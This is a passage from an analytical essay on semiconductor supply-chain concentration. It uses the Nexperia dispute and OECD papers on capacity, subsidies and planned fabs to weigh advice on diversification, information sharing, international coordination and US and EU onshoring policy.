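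The Chinese unit also took months to find substitute wafers. It began looking in late 2025 and had "gradually rebuilt" its supply chain by September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The article relies on the head of the Chinese unit, who has an interest in saying that the supply chain has been rebuilt. Nexperia has since sued Wingtech for $2 billion, alleging that the defendants built a separate supply chain in China to compete with it. Wingtech denies this, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

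A map by segment would probably not have revealed this weak point. China's share of assembly, testing and packaging is about 30%, only slightly above Taiwan's. In a map of wafer fabrication, Nexperia's fabs in Hamburg and Manchester count as European capacity. They make power and discrete chips, which more fabs can produce than any other type, so an analyst could reasonably have ranked these chips among the safest. Customs data might have shown that Europe imported many diodes and transistors from China, but not that a single plant finished so many of them.

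Nexperia's share of a narrower market would have been a better warning. Crellin (2025), in *China to exempt Nexperia chips from semiconductor export ban*, cites a Handelsblatt estimate that Nexperia supplies 49% of the electronic components used in Europe's car industry. That seems far too high as a share of value, since Nexperia's parts are cheap, but it may be plausible as a share of the number of parts. Even with that figure, to judge vulnerability an analyst would have had to trace the parts from Hamburg to Dongguan and on to the firms that build them into control units, then ask those firms how much stock they held and how quickly they could approve a replacement.

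## What does the paper advise governments to do, and does the advice follow?

In the abstract of the mapping paper, the OECD advises governments to consider diversifying supply chains and sharing information on markets and policies. It adds that stronger international collaboration and knowledge sharing "will be essential" for addressing vulnerabilities and managing disruptions. The abstract gives no costs or targets and does not rank segments by priority. Other OECD papers fill some of these gaps, and they make a clearer case for sharing information than for diversification, which is expensive and can go wrong.

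### What diversification buys, and what it costs

Suppose a carmaker buys a chip from one plant that has a 2% chance of stopping in any year. If it splits the order between two such plants that fail independently, the chance of losing the whole supply falls to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02), while the chance of losing half rises to 3.92% (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). The expected loss is still 2% of supply, but the carmaker gains because losing half its chips usually does much less than half the harm of losing them all. It can run down its stock, save the chips for its most profitable models and ask the other plant for more. Splitting the order doesn't help if one event stops both plants, as an export ban could if they are in the same country.

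This advice is based on the finding that the value chain is concentrated, and the market did little to reduce that concentration during the last shortage. According to the OECD's 2023 input-output paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, the value of trade in chips rose by nearly 30% between 2018 and 2021, but the leading economies' share of it remained stable.

Creating a second source is expensive, since a leading-edge plant requires an upfront investment of $10–20 billion, according to the same paper. Production may also cost more afterwards, because it loses some of the savings from specialisation, which lets firms manufacture in large volumes where costs are lowest. A government can't easily avoid these costs by paying for a small plant. In its December 2025 capacity paper, the OECD finds that the average advanced logic fab can start 72,000 wafers a month, in 8-inch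 equivalents, compared with 47,000 for mature logic. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are planning memory fabs that can start 330,000 to 450,000 a month. New fabs also compete for staff. The World Semiconductor Council (2026), which brings together the industry associations of China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States, cites an estimate that the industry will need more than a million additional skilled workers by 2030.

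The 2023 paper compares several ways to make supply more secure while keeping the benefits of global sourcing. Chip buyers can look for other suppliers, but according to the paper there is "only limited scope" for this because production is so concentrated and chips are so varied. Governments can encourage firms to buy from close allies. They can also bring production home, or "onshore" it, either by adding capacity for existing technologies or by developing leading-edge chips. Onshoring usually requires subsidies and some loss of efficiency.

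The paper argues for coordination among OECD economies, through bodies such as the EU-US Trade and Technology Council and the Chip 4 Alliance of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. No economy controls the whole chain, and according to the paper even large national programmes are unlikely to change that. Governments that act alone may just pay to move a plant from one ally to another, or fund so much capacity that everyone loses.

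This is compatible with the later advice to diversify. A carmaker can't switch to a supplier that doesn't exist, but several governments together may be able to help create one. The preference for coordination is a judgement, though, and isn't derived from the input-output tables. To show that coordination works better than onshoring, the OECD would need a model of how firms and governments respond to each policy.

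### Where the new fabs are going

Planned fabs show whether production is spreading out. The table lists the largest capacity additions in the December 2025 paper, in millions of wafer starts per month (8-inch equivalents). It includes both planned fabs and those under construction. A dash means the paper gives no third figure.

| Chip type | Largest addition | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | United States, 0.62 | Taiwan, 0.47 | – |
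| Mature logic | China, 0.81 | Japan, 0.18 | Germany, 0.09 |
| Analog | United States, 0.64 | China, 0.57 | Germany, 0.27 |
| Power and discrete | China, 0.48 | Germany, 0.32 | Japan, 0.19 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea, 2.36 | United States, 1.71 | China, 0.38 |
| Specialty memory | United States, 0.074 | Taiwan, 0.057 | – |

Most of the new capacity is in economies that already lead, and the OECD concludes that the existing concentration may persist. The figures for new capacity double count mixed fabs, as those for current capacity do, and companies may delay or cancel some of the projects.

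Advanced logic is the best case for diversification. If every project goes ahead, American capacity will rise from 0.84 to 1.46 million wafers a month and Taiwan's from 1.55 to 2.02 million. Taiwan will then have about 1.4 times the American capacity, down from 1.8 times.

The United States isn't among the five largest producers of commodity memory today but would become one. South Korea, however, is adding more capacity than the next five economies combined, and its total would grow from 1.9 to 2.5 times that of China, the second-largest producer. Buyers would gain a major new source of supply but would still rely heavily on South Korea.

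Mature logic capacity is becoming more concentrated. China's planned additions are three times those of Japan and Germany combined, and the OECD found none planned in Taiwan, the United States or South Korea. China's capacity would rise from 1.7 to 2.0 times Taiwan's. This matters because, according to the 2023 paper, the shortages that began in 2020 were especially severe for older logic chips, analog chips and optoelectronics. If those shortages recurred, the new American analog fabs could help, but the advanced logic fabs probably wouldn't.

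Building fabs in more countries also doesn't spread production across more companies. Micron, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Intel and Samsung account for more than 90% of the planned American capacity. A TSMC fab in Arizona protects its customers against an earthquake in Taiwan but not against trouble at TSMC, and it still depends on ASML for its EUV machines.

Few newcomers are building fabs. India has the most upcoming capacity outside the economies the OECD lists individually, but its current commercial fab capacity is zero, according to OECD Semiconductor Watch, a website run by Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution in India. The site also reports that the OECD's March 2026 review of the Dominican Republic, which has no chip firms, recommends circuit boards and chip packaging as realistic places to start.

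Funding packaging plants may be a better use of money than it sounds. They need much less capital than fabs, and Europe already had the fabs in the Nexperia dispute. A second packaging plant outside China would probably have done more for European carmakers than another fab in Germany.

### Spare capacity and excess capacity

A fab can take over another's work only if it has room, so some of its capacity has to stand idle in normal times. The OECD worries about both shortages and subsidies. Officials with the first concern call this idle capacity resilience, but those with the second may call it excess capacity.

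In June 2026 the OECD (2026) released a public database of the subsidies that 525 large industrial firms received between 2005 and 2024. Subsidies across 15 industries came to $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3% of the firms' revenue. Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support as firms in OECD countries, depending on the region. The OECD links subsidies to about 22% of expanding firms' market share gains, and to about 60% of the gains for Chinese firms, but it found no significant gains in productivity or profitability. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, warned that large and persistent subsidies can contribute to excess capacity.

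Chipmakers are among the most heavily subsidised firms. In the accompanying report, the OECD estimates their support at just over 2% of revenue worldwide, and at nearly 10% for firms based in China in 2021 and 2022. The true amounts may be higher because the database doesn't yet cover cheap government equity, which some governments have used to support chip companies. China rejected the report as one-sided. According to a response quoted in the South China Morning Post, the OECD overlooked Chinese firms' economies of scale, production efficiency and technology. The market share estimates cover all 15 industries together, from solar panels to steel, so they don't show how much subsidies helped chipmakers.

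The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that chip subsidies have risen considerably relative to revenue since at least 2020, with recent increases in most regions. The US CHIPS Act provides $39 billion in incentives for new and expanded fabs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). At the 2023 paper's prices, that would cover the full cost of only two to four leading-edge plants, so companies have to pay most of the cost themselves.

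Nobody can yet say how much spare capacity would be enough. Many mature fabs can switch between chip types, which makes it hard to tell whether there is already a surplus. The OECD plans to combine its capacity figures with demand data to look for excess capacity and work out which chips most need investment. Until it does, the advice to diversify gives governments little help in deciding what to build.

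### Sharing information

Information can help buyers and officials identify which parts have a single source while there is still time to build up stock or approve another supplier, though it can't replace a missing chip. It can also help a government see that others are already paying for the same kind of fab.

In *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2*, a paper for the German think tank now called interface, Kleinhans (2022) argues that one-off reports can't do this job. He proposes a permanent government unit to study inputs, production steps and finished chips. For each market, it would ask who the suppliers are, what keeps competitors out and how the technology works. The unit could start with something as narrow as the photoresists used with EUV light, and update its findings every six months. He suggests a budget in the tens of millions of euros, about a thousandth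 of what governments were preparing to spend on subsidies.

He also argues that companies, not governments, should watch for short-term disruptions. The Nexperia dispute supports this division of labour. China restricted exports only four days after the Dutch order, so no half-yearly survey would have caught the restrictions. But Nexperia's reliance on a single plant in Dongguan was a slow-changing fact that a permanent unit could have found well beforehand.

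Sharing information has its own risks. Companies may not want competitors to see their orders or inventories, and news of a possible shortage can make one worse. Kleinhans describes how American restrictions on Huawei led other Chinese firms to stockpile chips in case they were restricted next, which added to the global shortage.

Governments have been poor at sharing even basic facts about their policies. World Trade Organization rules require members to report their subsidies, but 70% made no report in 2025, up from 23% in 1995, according to the OECD. Partly for this reason, the OECD built its subsidies database from companies' financial statements.

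An exchange about government support for the chip industry has also slowed. The governments of the World Semiconductor Council's six member regions have reviewed 42 support programmes with the industry and begun reviewing 12 more. In June 2026 the Council noted that the governments had not said they would hold another workshop on support that year, and that they disagreed about what counts as support.

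The OECD's own data should improve. The OECD plans to extend its fab database to assembly, testing and packaging (ATP) and manufacturing equipment, and later to chemicals and other materials. The database would then cover packaging plants like the one in Dongguan and machines like ASML's.

### Collaboration, open trade and domestic production

The case for collaboration rests on the finding that countries depend on each other. EconPol similarly concludes from its trade data that policy has to go beyond trade restrictions, because the main suppliers of materials and equipment need one another. A country that blocks exports of a machine may lose access to the chips the machine makes. But mutual dependence didn't prevent the Nexperia dispute.

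In its December 2025 paper, the OECD calls for cooperation among "like-minded economies". If this cooperation excludes China, members can use it to coordinate their subsidies but not to settle a dispute with the largest producer of mature chips.

The World Semiconductor Council, which includes China's industry, asks for open markets and predictable trade rules. It notes that governments acknowledge no region can replicate the whole chain, and says their policies have made some vulnerabilities worse. This is what one would expect from members who profit from selling across borders, but the Nexperia case supports their view. The Council also objects to the March 2026 lapse of a World Trade Organization agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Countries may now charge duties on the design files and software that chip companies send between their offices and fabs.

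The United States government argues for producing chips at home. In January 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation on chip imports after a Commerce Department investigation. VATupdate's *Presidential Proclamation* (2026) summarises the investigation's findings that the country makes only about 10% of the chips it consumes and that its reliance on imports threatens national security, because weapons, critical infrastructure and AI all need chips. Domestic fabs have an advantage here because a foreign government can't stop their deliveries at the border, but they can still run out of imported gases, wafers or machine parts. Kleinhans also estimates that governments and their armed forces buy only about 1% of chips, so military needs alone would justify far less capacity than supplying the whole country would require.

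The measures that followed were narrower than the argument. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the president used the proclamation to put a 25% tariff on a small set of advanced chips and products containing them, and told the US Trade Representative to pursue negotiations with other countries. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that chips for American data centres are exempt. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to avoid harm, because data centres can't yet get enough advanced chips from American fabs. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August.

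Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that the government wants a broad chip tariff that exempts companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Such a tariff might well bring more fabs to the country, which would be diversification in one sense. It would also be the unilateral approach that the 2023 paper warns against, since a fab that moves to Arizona to avoid a tariff may be one that Germany or Japan was trying to attract.

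The European Union also wants to produce more chips itself. The European Commission (2026) has proposed chip legislation to secure supply and reduce dependencies in both cutting-edge and mature chips. Germany's planned fabs would help with power and analog chips, but Germany plans only a ninth as much mature logic capacity as China.
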